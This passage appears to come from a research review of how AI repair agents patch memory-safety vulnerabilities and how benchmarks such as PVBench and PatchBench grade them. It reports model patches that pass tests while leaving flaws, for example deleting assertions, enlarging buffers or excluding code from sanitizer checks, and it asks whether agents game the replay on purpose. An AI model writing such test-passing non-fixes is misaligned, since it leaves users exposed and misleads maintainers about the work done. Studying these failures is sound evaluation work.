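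These explanations come from examining failed runs. Nobody has yet tested them by removing Martian's restriction or repairing Buttercup's retrieval and measuring the difference. The false discovery rates are consistent with them, though. When Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped the crash, their patches were correct about as often as Codex's, although they may have stopped it mainly on the easier tasks. Codex's advantage over those two was mostly that it produced plausible patches more often, and about two in five of those patches still failed the stricter checks.

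## Maintainers' tests, 2026: how many passing patches are wrong

A reproducer doesn't specify the correct result, so it can't show that a patched program produces it. A maintainer test specifies that result for the crashing input or a similar one. In 2026, two studies collected maintainer tests from old fixes and ran them on model-written patches. Between a third and a half of the patches that had stopped the crash failed these tests, depending on the system and the model.

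### The `range()` bug in PHP

The PHP bug mentioned earlier shows how much the expected answer matters. `range(a, b)` lists the values from `a` to `b`. According to the manual page for PHP's *range*, it returns a sequence of bytes, in effect characters, if both ends are strings, and numbers otherwise. Even before Banyard's *PHP RFC* (2023) proposed clearer rules, PHP treated both ends as numbers if either was a one-digit string. So `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 in steps of one. In 2024 a user reported that this call crashed the interpreter.

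Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, trace the crash to the code that chooses between characters and numbers. PHP has a numeric code for each type: 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If either end has a code of 6 or more, the function adds the two codes and compares the sum with twice the string code, which is 12:

```c
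if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)
```

If the two codes add up to less than 12, the program treats both ends as numbers. Otherwise it reads both as strings. Two strings make 12, and a floating-point number with a string makes 11, so a total below 12 should mean that a number is present. But codes 5 and 7 also add up to 12, so the program skips the numeric branch, reads 9.9 as a string, and dereferences a value that isn't an address.

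The published accounts disagree about which call triggers the crash. Yu and colleagues say the crash comes from pairing a number with an array, and Le and colleagues give the reproducer as `range(9.9, [])`. But the maintainers' test is titled "range(9.9, '0') causes segmentation fault". With the ordinary string code, the codes for that call's two arguments would add up to 11, and the call would work correctly. Apparently the interpreter also uses code 7 to mark a one-digit string, which could be either a number or a character. If so, the maintainers' test runs the original crashing input and adds only the expected answer.

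PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct comparison:

```c
if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING) {
```

Any call with a floating-point end now goes to the numeric branch, because 5 is less than 6. The model's patch did not change the faulty sum. It added a check just before the two string reads that raises the error "must be a string" if either argument is not a string.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. The maintainers' test runs `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the output with a list of ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. PHP prints that list with the developers' patch, but with the model's patch it stops with an uncaught `ValueError`, even though the call is valid.

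### PVBench

Yu and colleagues' collection, PVBench, contains 209 such cases from 20 open-source C and C++ projects. They reviewed ten years of reported vulnerabilities and kept a case only if it had build scripts, a working reproducer, a functional test suite and a maintainer test. They also excluded fixes that changed the program's features, because the maintainer test might then check for a feature that the unpatched program never had. PHP supplied 43 cases, CPython 33, LLVM 26 and the JavaScript engine V8 24. The most common flaws are null-pointer dereferences (52), assertions that an input can trigger (40), heap overflows (34) and uses of freed memory (32).

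Projects record the expected result in different ways. In libxml2, an XML library, the test consists of an input file and a file with the exact expected output. One reproducer is a schema that declares an element as a substitute for itself, and the fixed program must print a particular error message about the circular definition. For the data library HDF5, the reproducer is a short C program that calls several library functions. The developers added assertions requiring the call that used to crash to return the library's failure code. CPython's tests are Python scripts. One reproducer calls `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`, and the test requires both this call and a second one, which passes `123` instead of `None`, to raise a `TypeError`.

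Developers can write an output test by running the fixed program on the reproducer and saving what it prints. Five of the 20 projects have scripts that do this. Maintainer tests therefore depend on an existing fix, so evaluators can use them to grade a repair system on old bugs, but a repair loop can't use them on a new one.

The experiment tested PatchAgent, San2Patch and a multi-language version of SWE-Agent, a general coding agent. Zheng Yu led both this study and the work on PatchAgent. Each system ran with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and made five attempts at every vulnerability with each model, for 1,045 attempts per combination. A patch passed the basic tests if it stopped the crash and the project's existing tests still passed.

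| System | Model | Passed basic tests, of 1,045 | Also passed maintainer test | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 523 | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 465 | 41.7% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 217 | 49.8% |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 205 | 48.2% |
| SWE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 205 | 32.3% |
| SWE-Agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 87 | 42.0% |
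| All | | 2,952 | 1,702 | 42.3% |

(For SWE-Agent with GPT-4.1, the paper prints 41.3%, but its counts give 42.0%.)

Of the 2,952 patches that passed the basic tests, 1,250 failed the maintainer test. Small test suites can't be the whole explanation, because LLVM has about 128,700 existing tests, V8 53,700 and CPython 48,600. A suite of that size can still lack a test for the behaviour around a particular bug, particularly since the developers wrote the suite before they knew about the bug.

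The 2,952 patches all come from the same 209 vulnerabilities, and their outcomes cluster heavily. Each vulnerability could receive up to 30 patches, from five attempts by each of six combinations.

| Patches that passed the basic tests | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| All passed the maintainer test | 65 |
| Some passed and some failed | 71 |
| All failed the maintainer test | 59 |

Yu and colleagues infer from this clustering that success depends much more on the vulnerability than on the tool. The 59 cases in which every plausible patch failed fit that explanation if the models kept making the same mistake. But those cases could also occur if the test accepted only one design of fix and the models reasonably chose another.

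False discovery rates were high for null-pointer dereferences and stack overflows. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models apply a standard remedy for each, a null check or a bounds check, without determining why the bad value arose. Triggerable assertions were the hardest flaws to patch, but patches for them that passed the basic tests were more reliable than those for other flaw types.

### Why the patches failed

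The team compared each of the 1,250 failed patches with the developers' fix and assigned it a cause.

| Cause | Patches | What the patch did |
|---|---|---|
| Specification violation | 680 (54.4%) | Changed the right code but broke behaviour that the project documents or requires |
| Incorrect root cause | 515 (41.2%) | Changed a different function from the one the developers changed |
| Poor code practice | 55 (4.4%) | Changed the right code and kept to the specification, but used unsound or badly placed code |

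These figures come from the paper's table of causes. Its running text gives slightly different percentages for the two largest groups.

The guard in `range()` is a specification violation. The model's patch for a crash in CPython illustrates an incorrect root cause. Each of Python's syntax-tree classes has a `_fields` attribute that lists the names of its parts. If a script deletes the attribute and then creates an object of the class, the interpreter passes a null pointer to `PySequence_Contains` and crashes there. The model added a null check to that function. The developers instead changed `ast_type_init`, the function that sets up the object. It had treated `_fields` as optional, although the documentation says every such class has it. After their change, setup stops with an error as soon as the attribute is missing.

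One example of what the team meant by poor code practice is a patch for LLVM. The program added a size to an offset, and the sum could overflow. The model's patch computed the sum and then checked whether it was larger than the offset. In C++, signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour, so a compiler may assume it never happens and remove the check. The developers instead used an LLVM function that adds two numbers and safely reports an overflow.

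The categories overlap. In another patch classed as poor code practice, the model added an early return for when a PHP object's node was null, although the function already had an `else` branch for that case further down. The early return skipped that branch, so the patch arguably changed the function's behaviour as well as being bad style.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the code and the crash may not give a model enough information, and that repair systems should also read manuals, interface specifications and coding guidelines. They did not test whether access to documentation lowers the failure rate. The rule that the `range()` guard broke is in PHP's public manual, so looking it up might have prevented that mistake.

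Yu and colleagues also compared the 1,702 patches that passed the maintainer test with the developers' fixes. They judged 1,266 (74.4%) equivalent, meaning the patch changed the same function, with the same logic and the same amount of computation. Another 208 were correct but less clear, and 56 were correct but did more work than necessary. In one of these 56, the model set every field of a new CPython object to null before filling it, while the developers recorded how many fields the program had filled. The remaining 172 (10.1%) bypassed a check, for example by deleting an assertion, and Yu and colleagues count them as incorrect even though they passed every test.

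The 74.4% is their main evidence that maintainer tests are reliable. It shows that a patch that passes is usually right, but not how many correct patches fail. A test that rejected every unusual fix would raise the figure, because only close copies of the developers' patch would pass. Zhang and colleagues judged CodeRover-S's patches by reading them and found that only 13 of the 40 correct ones were equivalent to the developers' fixes. Their study used different bugs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

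### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025. Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, using 112 bugs from 84 projects (25 bugs in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust). They ran three Claude models in the same agent software, OpenCode, and gave them instructions for building and testing each project but not the reproducer. Each model had one attempt per bug, limited to 30 minutes and 500 turns.

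| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed regression tests | Passed maintainer test | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The regression tests barely distinguish the models, and in these runs they gave almost no warning that a patch would fail the maintainer test.

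From Sonnet 4.0, the oldest model, to Opus 4.7, the newest, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 percentage points (14 bugs) and the share of maintainer tests passed rose by 16.9 (19 bugs). Opus 4.7 must therefore also have done better on bugs whose crashes Sonnet 4.0 could already stop. Le and colleagues write that the maintainer-test rate improved much more slowly than the rate of stopped crashes, but their figures support this only for the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5. The figures better support their other conclusion, that a benchmark that only replays the reproducer would leave little room for improvement. It would score Opus 4.7 at 90%, although the model failed the maintainer test for 44 of the 112 bugs.

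The C and C++ results are considerably worse than the average. Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash for 23 of the 25 C and C++ bugs, but only nine of those patches passed the maintainers' tests. That is a false discovery rate of about 61%, compared with about 40% for Go and 33% for Rust. The paper doesn't break down the newer models' results by language. The C and C++ estimate is rough because there are so few bugs. It is also not independent of PVBench, because the two studies share two researchers and all ten of the C and C++ projects are also in PVBench.

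### What the agent knew

Le and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.0 with different information in the task. In one comparison, they added the evaluator's build and test scripts to the prompt. In another, they kept those scripts and added the reproducer. For Go, the reproducer was a short program, and the prompt included its source code. For C and C++, it was usually an input file, and the prompt gave its path. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

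| Information added | Bugs | Crashes stopped, without → with | Maintainer tests passed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test scripts | 25 C/C++ | 18 → 23 | 7 → 9 |
| Build and test scripts | 62 Go | 45 → 43 | 25 → 26 |
| Build and test scripts | 25 Rust | 20 → 21 | 14 → 14 |
| Reproducer as source code | 62 Go | 43 → 59 | 26 → 30 |
| Reproducer as a file | 25 C/C++ | 23 → 23 | 9 → 9 |

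The build scripts helped mainly with C and C++, where every project has its own way of compiling. Go and Rust each have standard commands that an agent can guess. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports that the success rate for C and C++ rose 20 points with no change to the model. That rate counts patches that stopped the crash. Only two more of the 25 patches passed the maintainer test.

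A Go reproducer specifies which function to call, with which arguments, and often the expected result. Given the reproducer, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 16 more crashes in replay but passed only four more maintainer tests, so the false discovery rate rose from about 40% to 49%.

The last row, which is the most relevant to repair loops, shows that adding the crashing file changed neither count. The bug description already included a sanitizer report, and the model could stop 92% of the crashes with that alone, so the file could have raised the first count only slightly. The second count could have risen much more, but it didn't. This is one run on 25 bugs, and Le and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, but it gives no sign that replaying the crash leads a model to the fix the developers wanted.

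These results also make published scores hard to compare. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets, and none measured how much build instructions changed its results.

### Valid fixes that fail

A maintainer test checks for the result the developers chose, though sometimes another result would have been just as good. One Exiv2 test in PVBench requires the program to exit with code 253 and print an exact message, and the libxml2 test described above requires one particular sentence. A patch that safely rejects the same malformed file but words the error differently will fail, even though it fixes the vulnerability and a maintainer could quickly correct the wording.

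A correct patch can be marked as a failure before the test runs. Le and colleagues describe a case in Fiber, a web framework for Go, where the agent fixed the root cause of the flaw and then updated an existing test to cover it. Fiber's maintainers had changed the same lines of that test file, so the edits conflicted when the evaluation script tried to insert the maintainers' version, and the script recorded the patch as failed. In one full run, such conflicts affected as many as 32% of the cases. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' test.

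*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had the same problem in a different kind of benchmark. It covers 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, where typical flaws include cross-site scripting and faulty authentication rather than memory errors. Wei, Zeng and colleagues took the security tests for 192 vulnerabilities from public material, mainly tests that the developers had committed with or near the fix, and wrote the other 38 tests by hand. A patch had to pass both the security test and the project's unit tests. The best result in 2025 was 53 of 230, from SWE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

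In July 2026 the benchmark's maintainers released a revised version, PatchEval-Verified. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), the project's documentation, explains that some of the adapted tests were too closely tied to one way of writing the patch. The new tests check whether the vulnerability is gone. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 193 of the 230 cases (83.9%), and Qwen 3.7 Plus had the lowest listed score, 144.

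The rise from 53 to 193 came with much newer models as well as revised tests, so it does not measure how many valid patches the old tests had rejected. The documentation does not list any one model's score on both versions or the number of tests that changed. Some tests became stricter, and according to the documentation, the official fix for a vulnerability may now fail. The revision does show that tests taken from developers' fixes can wrongly reject patches often enough for a benchmark's maintainers to rewrite them.

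The two teams that used maintainer tests for crashes interpret the pass rate in opposite ways. Yu and colleagues call it an upper bound on the share of correct patches because some wrong patches pass, while Le and colleagues call it a lower bound because some correct patches fail. Both kinds of error occur, so the pass rate is not strictly an upper or a lower bound.

PVBench's counts suggest that roughly 29% to 48% of passing patches are wrong, depending on how many of the rejected patches were valid. Yu and colleagues have no category for valid patches that failed. Such patches are most likely to be among the 515 that changed a different function from the one the developers changed, since a program can often block the same flaw at more than one point. If all 515 were valid, along with the 55 that the team faulted for poor code, the wrong patches would be the 680 that violated the specification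 and the 172 that passed by getting round a check. That is 852 of 2,952, or 29%. If every rejection was deserved, the total is 1,422, or 48%.

The true figure could be lower than 29%, because some of the 680 may have differed from the expected result only in the wording of an error. But the 29% already assumes, very generously, that every patch in a different function was valid. In the CPython example, the model's patch left the faulty setup code unchanged and handled only one of its consequences.

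Evaluations that don't depend on exact output give a similar rate. In the AI Cyber Challenge rerun, experts who could accept a fix of any design rejected 38% and 46% of the two agents' passing patches. PVBench's 42% is therefore a believable estimate for systems running 2025 models, although the second digit isn't reliable. It is probably too high for newer models. Opus 4.7's rate was 33% on maintainers' tests, and Team Atlanta, which judged patches by reading them, put the best 2026 agents' rate at about 20%.

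## How a patch stops the crash and leaves the flaw

Wrong patches that pass a crash replay tend to fall into a few types, which a short program can illustrate. The program reads a tag from a file. The first byte gives the tag's length, and the file format allows at most 16 bytes.

```c
void read_tag(FILE *f) {
    int len = fgetc(f);              // one byte, so at most 255
    char *tag = calloc(16, 1);
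    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
        tag[i] = fgetc(f);           // the crash
    printf("tag: %.16s\n", tag);     // prints at most 16 characters
    free(tag);
}
```

The reproducer is a file in which `len` is 40. The loop would write 24 bytes past the end of the buffer, but AddressSanitizer stops the program at the first of them. If `len` is above 16, the correct fix prints "bad length" and returns before the loop starts. The table compares this fix with five others. Any patch that rejects a file prints the same message.

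| Patch | `len` = 40 (reproducer) | `len` = 200 | `len` = 12 (benign) | Expected output for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject `len` above 16 (correct) | Rejected | Rejected | Tag printed | All three |
| Return if `len` is 40 | Rejected | Overflow reported | Tag printed | 40 and 12 |
| Reject `len` above 8 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | 40 and 200 |
| Delete the copy | Blank tag | Blank tag | Blank tag | None |
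| Enlarge the buffer to 64 | Tag cut to 16 bytes | Overflow reported | Tag printed | 12 |
| Exclude the function from sanitizer checks | Tag cut to 16 bytes, 24 bytes overwritten | Tag cut to 16 bytes, 184 bytes overwritten | Tag printed | 12 |

All six patches pass the replay. The versions with the check for exactly 40 and the 64-byte buffer still overflow on the file with `len` = 200. The program never overflows with the limit of 8 or the copy deleted, and only its output for the benign file shows that it no longer handles an ordinary tag correctly. The excluded function is harder to catch because the program still corrupts memory but will probably keep running, and the only visible sign is that it prints a tag when it should print "bad length".

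Three inputs are also too few to prove a patch correct. A patch that rejects `len >= 16` gives the expected output for all three files but also rejects a legal 16-byte tag.

### Guards that are too narrow

Shen and colleagues examined patches that stopped the original crash on their benchmark, PatchBench, but failed one of its later checks. The most common fault was a narrow local check, where the agent adds a bounds check, a null check, a resize or an early return near the location in the sanitizer report. This blocks the reproducer's path to the flaw but leaves other paths open.

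| Agent and model | Stopped the crash but failed later | Narrow local check | Crashed on a variant input | Failed only on benign inputs or unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 41 | 33 | 48 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 47 | 47 | 40 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 39 | 36 | 36 |

The third column is the researchers' count, and the last two follow from the pass rates in the paper. Narrow checks make up about half of the failures for all three agents. Only 33 of Codex's patches crashed on a variant input, so at least eight of its 41 narrow checks must have stopped every crashing input that the fuzzers found. Those patches failed because the program gave a wrong result or failed a unit test.

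In a bug from RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, Codex resized an array just before the line that overflowed it. This protected that array, but other crashing inputs carried the same malformed values to different arrays further on. The patch is still less crude than a check for `len` = 40, which protects against only one value.

The share of narrow checks is probably lower on ordinary bugs than on PatchBench. Every proper fix in PatchBench lies outside the crash stack, so a check near the crash was unlikely to be the right repair.

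### Patches that change the program's results

Some patches prevent every known crash but leave the program producing incorrect output. In Assimp, a library that imports 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This stopped the overflow, but the program now returned a different mesh layout and number of faces from the correctly patched version.

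Other patches reject too much, like the limit of 8 in the example. Shen and colleagues found this less often, since most of the checks that agents added were too narrow. They give totals only for narrow checks, but they break down one group of 18 Codex patches that passed everything except a comparison of the program's output on benign inputs. Fifteen left or caused wrong results because the agent had not found the faulty code, as in the Assimp case, and three rejected valid input. The researchers read all 18 and found that none had failed because of a mistake in the comparison.

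Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance between narrow and broad repairs for a quite different kind of flaw. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, they tested repair agents on 41 vulnerabilities in which an attack works through the output of a language model built into the software. Of 571 failed attempts, 219 produced a patch that kept the program's ordinary functions working but left an attack open, and another 120 blocked the attacks but broke an ordinary function.

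In one case, the repair agent's check was too broad. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, ran database queries that a model had written. An attacker could create files by getting the model to write an `ATTACH DATABASE` command. The agent's patch searched each query for dangerous keywords, so it also refused harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The developers instead set the database engine to deny the action itself, and ordinary queries still worked.

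Deleting the faulty code stops the crash but also removes whatever the code was meant to do. To fix a bug in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, Buttercup removed the whole block that extracts metadata from encrypted (TLS) connections. The unsafe copies no longer ran, so they could not overflow. Deletion may still be the proper repair in some cases, such as removing the second `free` when a program frees the same memory twice.

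Outright removal of functionality seems to be uncommon in at least one other setting. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) counts only four patches that removed too much functionality among 319 model-written patches for Java vulnerabilities. Another 33 passed every functional test but left the program exploitable. Those models were not working from a crash replay. Deleting code can easily stop a replayed crash, so excessive removal may well be more common in a repair loop.

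### Larger buffers and sidestepped assertions

Another type appears in PVBench, where 172 patches passed even the maintainers' tests by bypassing a check. Yu and colleagues call this "check circumvention" and describe two forms.

For out-of-bounds accesses, the patch often allocated far more memory than the program needed, when it should have calculated the right size or corrected the index. In the worked example, a patch that enlarged the buffer to 64 bytes would fail a maintainer test, because the test would expect "bad length" for the 40-byte tag. But if the format allowed tags of up to 255 bytes, and the developers had fixed the bug by allocating `len` bytes and printing the whole tag, their test would expect all 40 bytes. A patch that enlarged the buffer to 64 bytes and printed the whole tag would then pass, even though a 200-byte tag would still overflow the buffer.

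A larger buffer is not always wrong. Since `len` is a single byte, a 255-byte buffer could never overflow, although the program would still accept tags that the format forbids. Yu and colleagues also note that patches for integer overflows were fairly reliable, possibly because developers often fix these bugs by switching to a larger data type.

The other form concerns assertions, which stop a program when a condition that should always hold is false. Some patches deleted the assertion, and others changed a variable just before it to make the condition true. If `read_tag` contained `assert(len <= 16)`, a patch could set `len` to 16 whenever it was larger. The assertion would pass and the loop would stay inside the buffer, but the last 24 bytes of the 40-byte tag would remain unread. If the program read another record next, it would treat those bytes as the start of that record.

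Yu and colleagues do not say how many of the 172 patches took each form. The share varied somewhat between systems:

| System | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 43 of 523 (8.2%) | 41 of 465 (8.8%) |
| San2Patch | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 25 of 205 (12.2%) |
| SWE-Agent | 23 of 205 (11.2%) | 8 of 87 (9.2%) |

The experiment probably produced more than 172 such patches. Yu and colleagues looked for circumvention only among patches that passed the maintainer test. They sorted the patches that failed it by other criteria, and some of those may also have circumvented a check.

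### Silencing the test itself

Unlike the other wrong patches, one that excludes a function from AddressSanitizer's checks leaves the program's behavior unchanged. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report a model-written patch of this kind, so their studies give no estimate of how often it happens. The worked example includes it based on how the sanitizer works.

The closest case in PatchBench's source data came from human developers. The ARVO dataset lists a commit to Skia, a graphics library, as the fix for a heap overflow. According to Shen and colleagues, the commit deleted a macro, which changed the width of a data type and therefore how the fuzzing code decoded its input. The old reproducer no longer triggered the crash, but the flaw remained. The commit still passed the usual test for a fix, which checks that the program crashes on the reproducer before the change and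 runs normally afterwards.

The deleted macro had "LEGACY" in its name, so the developers may have been clearing out old code. If so, they didn't intend the change as a repair, and it counts as one only because ARVO paired it with the crash. A repair agent that made the same edit would appear to have tampered with the test.

### Misunderstanding, an easy pass or a deliberate one

A model may write a bad patch because it misdiagnoses the bug and mistakes the patch for a fix. It may also identify the deeper flaw but settle for the easiest edit that passes, or deliberately write a patch that passes the test and leaves the flaw in place. More information about the program should help a model that misdiagnoses the bug, but it may do little for one that has already located the flaw.

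The diff alone doesn't show why the model chose a 64-byte buffer. The model may have mistaken 64 bytes for the format's limit, not looked the limit up, or sized the buffer only to fit the reproducer's 40 bytes.

Researchers sometimes describe such patches in terms that suggest a motive. Yu and colleagues write that check-circumventing patches treat safety checks "as obstacles to avoid", which sounds deliberate, but also that some of these patches disable assertions "without understanding why the assertions were violated", which sounds like misunderstanding. They classified the patches by comparing them with the developers' fixes, and that method can't distinguish deliberate avoidance from misunderstanding. Shen and colleagues similarly say that agents "exploit benchmark structures", but their evidence is where the patches changed the code and which checks the patches failed.

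A correct diff is also weak evidence of understanding, because the model may have seen the fix in training. On SEC-bench, Shen and colleagues scored how closely each patch resembled the developers' own. They classed 22.0% of Codex's patches as probably memorised, compared with 8.3% when the same model, without the agent, was given only the code around the fix. In one OpenEXR bug, Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place with the same return value. The researchers acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data. The agent might also match the developers' fix more often because access to the whole repository helps it understand the bug, especially if the fix is an obvious bounds check.

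An agent's transcript, which records its written reasoning, commands and edits, can provide more evidence. Misunderstanding is the easiest of the three explanations to support, because the transcript shows which code the agent read and how it explained the crash. Wang and colleagues ran PatchAgent ten times on each bug and studied the 24 it never repaired. They treated the location of the developers' fix as the correct place for a patch.

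| What happened | Bugs |
|---|---|
| PatchAgent never found or examined the correct location | 9 |
| It examined the correct line, then made its edit elsewhere | 9 |
| It stayed at the correct line, but its patches failed to compile or to stop the crash | 6 |

The nine bugs in the first row fit misunderstanding well, since the agent never looked at the code that the developers changed. The nine in the second row are harder to interpret. In a buffer overflow in the spell checker Hunspell, for instance, PatchAgent identified the right location and then patched a nearby one. Wang and colleagues blame the long call chains and unrelated code that had built up in the model's context, though the patch could also look like a choice of the easier edit. An agent may also read a line without recognising it as the source of the flaw. All 24 bugs ended without a passing patch, so they show how agents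 lose track of a bug but only suggest how agents produce wrong patches that pass.

An experiment by 1Password, a password-manager company, also points to misunderstanding of the bug as a cause of bad patches. Researchers gave repair tools correct or incorrect guidance before the tools started work. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports a success rate of 65% with correct guidance and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. The result doesn't rule out a preference for easy edits, because good guidance can also make the correct fix the easiest one to write. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* mentions feedback that the company's choice of constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

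A transcript would show that an agent settled for an easy edit only if it contained a correct account of the flaw followed by a smaller change that left the flaw in place. Shen and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but their setup would have made it easy. The prompt told agents to fix the root cause and keep the program functionally correct, but the only commands it gave them for verifying the result were one to build the program and one to replay the reproducer. An agent that stopped once the reproducer no longer triggered a crash had done all the testing that the prompt described. Codex used up its budget on only 6.6% of the tasks, so it usually ended the work itself. This is equally consistent with settling for an easy pass and with sincerely believing that the work was finished.

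Evidence of deliberate targeting would have to be more specific. It might show an agent searching for how the script detects a crash, trying to switch off the sanitizer, or writing that the flaw remains but the replay will pass. Context would still matter, because an agent may temporarily disable a check while diagnosing a bug, and one that openly describes its patch as a stopgap is not hiding the flaw. A transcript in which the agent acknowledges the remaining flaw and then reports the bug as fixed would be stronger evidence. None of the cases that Shen, Yu and Wang and their colleagues describe includes evidence of this kind.

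The test may have influenced a patch even if the model never wrote that it planned to pass the replay. The written reasoning may leave out the reason for the edit, and a model can have a habit of adding guards near a crash.

Researchers could separate the explanations better by giving an agent the same information about a bug twice and changing only what it is told about the grading. For example, they could tell it the second time that hidden tests will include other crashing files and ordinary ones. If its patches improved, the agent must already have been able to write better ones. Le and colleagues came closest to this comparison when they added the reproducer's source code to the prompt for Go bugs, but that gave the model more information about both the bug and the test.

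## Fixing at the crash site or at the root cause

A crash stack leaves out any function that has already returned, as `table_size` had in the earlier example. The stack reliably shows how execution reached the bad access, but it includes the source of the bad value only if the function responsible has not yet returned.

*RootSink* (Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that pairs crashes with likely places to repair them, using a bug from pjsip, a library for internet calls, as an example. A network message declares the length of each of its attributes, and the decoder checks that length against the number of bytes left. The check leaves out the attribute's four-byte header, so a crafted message passes it and a copy three calls deeper reads past the end of the buffer. The function responsible is still on the call stack when the crash occurs.

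To find those places, they split each developers' fix into its separate blocks of changed lines, applied the blocks one at a time and replayed the reproducer. If a single block stopped the crash, they recorded where it was. They could place 1,162 such blocks relative to the crash:

| Position of the block | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within five lines of the crash | 234 | 20% |
| Elsewhere in the crashing function | 209 | 18% |
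| In a caller on the crash stack | 306 | 26% |
| Off the crash stack | 413 | 36% |

So about 64% of these repairs were on the stack, close to the 60% in the older study of Firefox crash reports that Wang and colleagues cite. In 21% of the bugs from ARVO, the developers' fix touched no file on the crash stack. Counting the allocation and free stacks in the sanitizer report as well lowers this a little, to 14%.

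A block that stops the crash isn't always where the mistake was. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not built the dataset, reviewed 53 of these locations. One judged 68% of them to be the actual defect, and the other judged 92%. The method also leaves out bugs whose fix works only when several blocks are applied together.

Two crashes at the same line can come from different defects. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a review that checks whether pairs of crashes share a defect. Under the review's rules, a shared crash site is not enough evidence, and the reviewer has to trace where the program creates the bad state.

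### A compiler bug that crashes the virtual machine

The vulnerability CVE-2022-1276 in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, is an example of a crash far from the flaw that causes it. OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022) describes an out-of-bounds read in the function `mrb_get_args` that may allow arbitrary code execution. Shen and colleagues trace the flaw to another part of the program.

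mruby first compiles a script to bytecode, and a virtual machine then runs the bytecode. If a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each in its own register. From 15 upwards, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine's `mrb_get_args` looks at the argument count to decide which of the two layouts it is reading.

In Ruby, assigning to part of a string is a method call. The assigned value takes up one argument slot, and keyword arguments take up another. With 13 ordinary arguments, the total is 15, so the compiler should pack the arguments into an array. The compiler function `gen_assignment` sets the limit to 13 for this case, but a later condition uses 14, so the arguments stay unpacked. The virtual machine gets a count of 15, treats the first argument as a pointer to an array, and reads memory that it shouldn't. The compiler has finished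 by then, so none of its functions can be on the crash stack.

The developers corrected the packing condition in the compiler. The agent's patch instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the first argument is an array. The reproducer no longer triggers the crash, but the bug remains in two ways.

The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, but the agent protected only one. A similar assignment to part of an array, rather than a string, still causes an out-of-bounds read that a fuzzer could find.

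Second, the first argument may happen to be an array. The check then passes, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list. The method runs with the wrong arguments and returns a wrong answer. The program makes no invalid memory access, so a sanitizer reports nothing, however many inputs the evaluator tries.

### How often agents edit the crash stack

Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 300 tasks in SEC-bench to measure how often it edits functions on the crash stack. It stopped the crash in 97.3% of the tasks, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the stack. In the 92 tasks where the developers' fix was outside the stack, 64% of Codex's patches still changed a function on it.

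The 81% is unremarkable by itself, because the developers also fixed most of these bugs in functions on the stack trace. The two figures together imply that Codex edited a function on the trace in nearly 90% of those cases. It edited code outside the trace more often when the flaw was there, but even then it usually patched a function that the sanitizer had listed.

A patch to a function in the stack trace can be correct even when the developers' fix is outside the trace, but the location of an edit is still a fairly good warning sign. In PVBench, 41% of the failed patches changed a different function from the one the developers changed.

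### Ranking functions before the agent starts

Kumushi, the system that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, tries to give the agent better places to look. It builds a ranked list of functions before the agent makes any edits:

1. **Find more crashes.** The fuzzer AFL++ mutates the reproducer for 12 hours and keeps only inputs that still crash the program. Such inputs usually reach the same flaw by different routes.
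2. **Record what ran.** Kumushi replays each input on a build with a hook at the start of every function, and adds every function that ran to a pool of candidates. It also adds the crash stack.
3. **Search the source.** CodeQL, a tool for querying code, finds variables that feed into the crash line and functions that read or write matching variables. Kumushi also follows calls outwards from up to ten functions in the sanitizer report. This can catch a function that matters but didn't run on any of the inputs.
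4. **Score and shorten.** Kumushi discards test code and standard-library functions, scores the rest and keeps 20. Towards the end of the list, it favours files that aren't yet represented.

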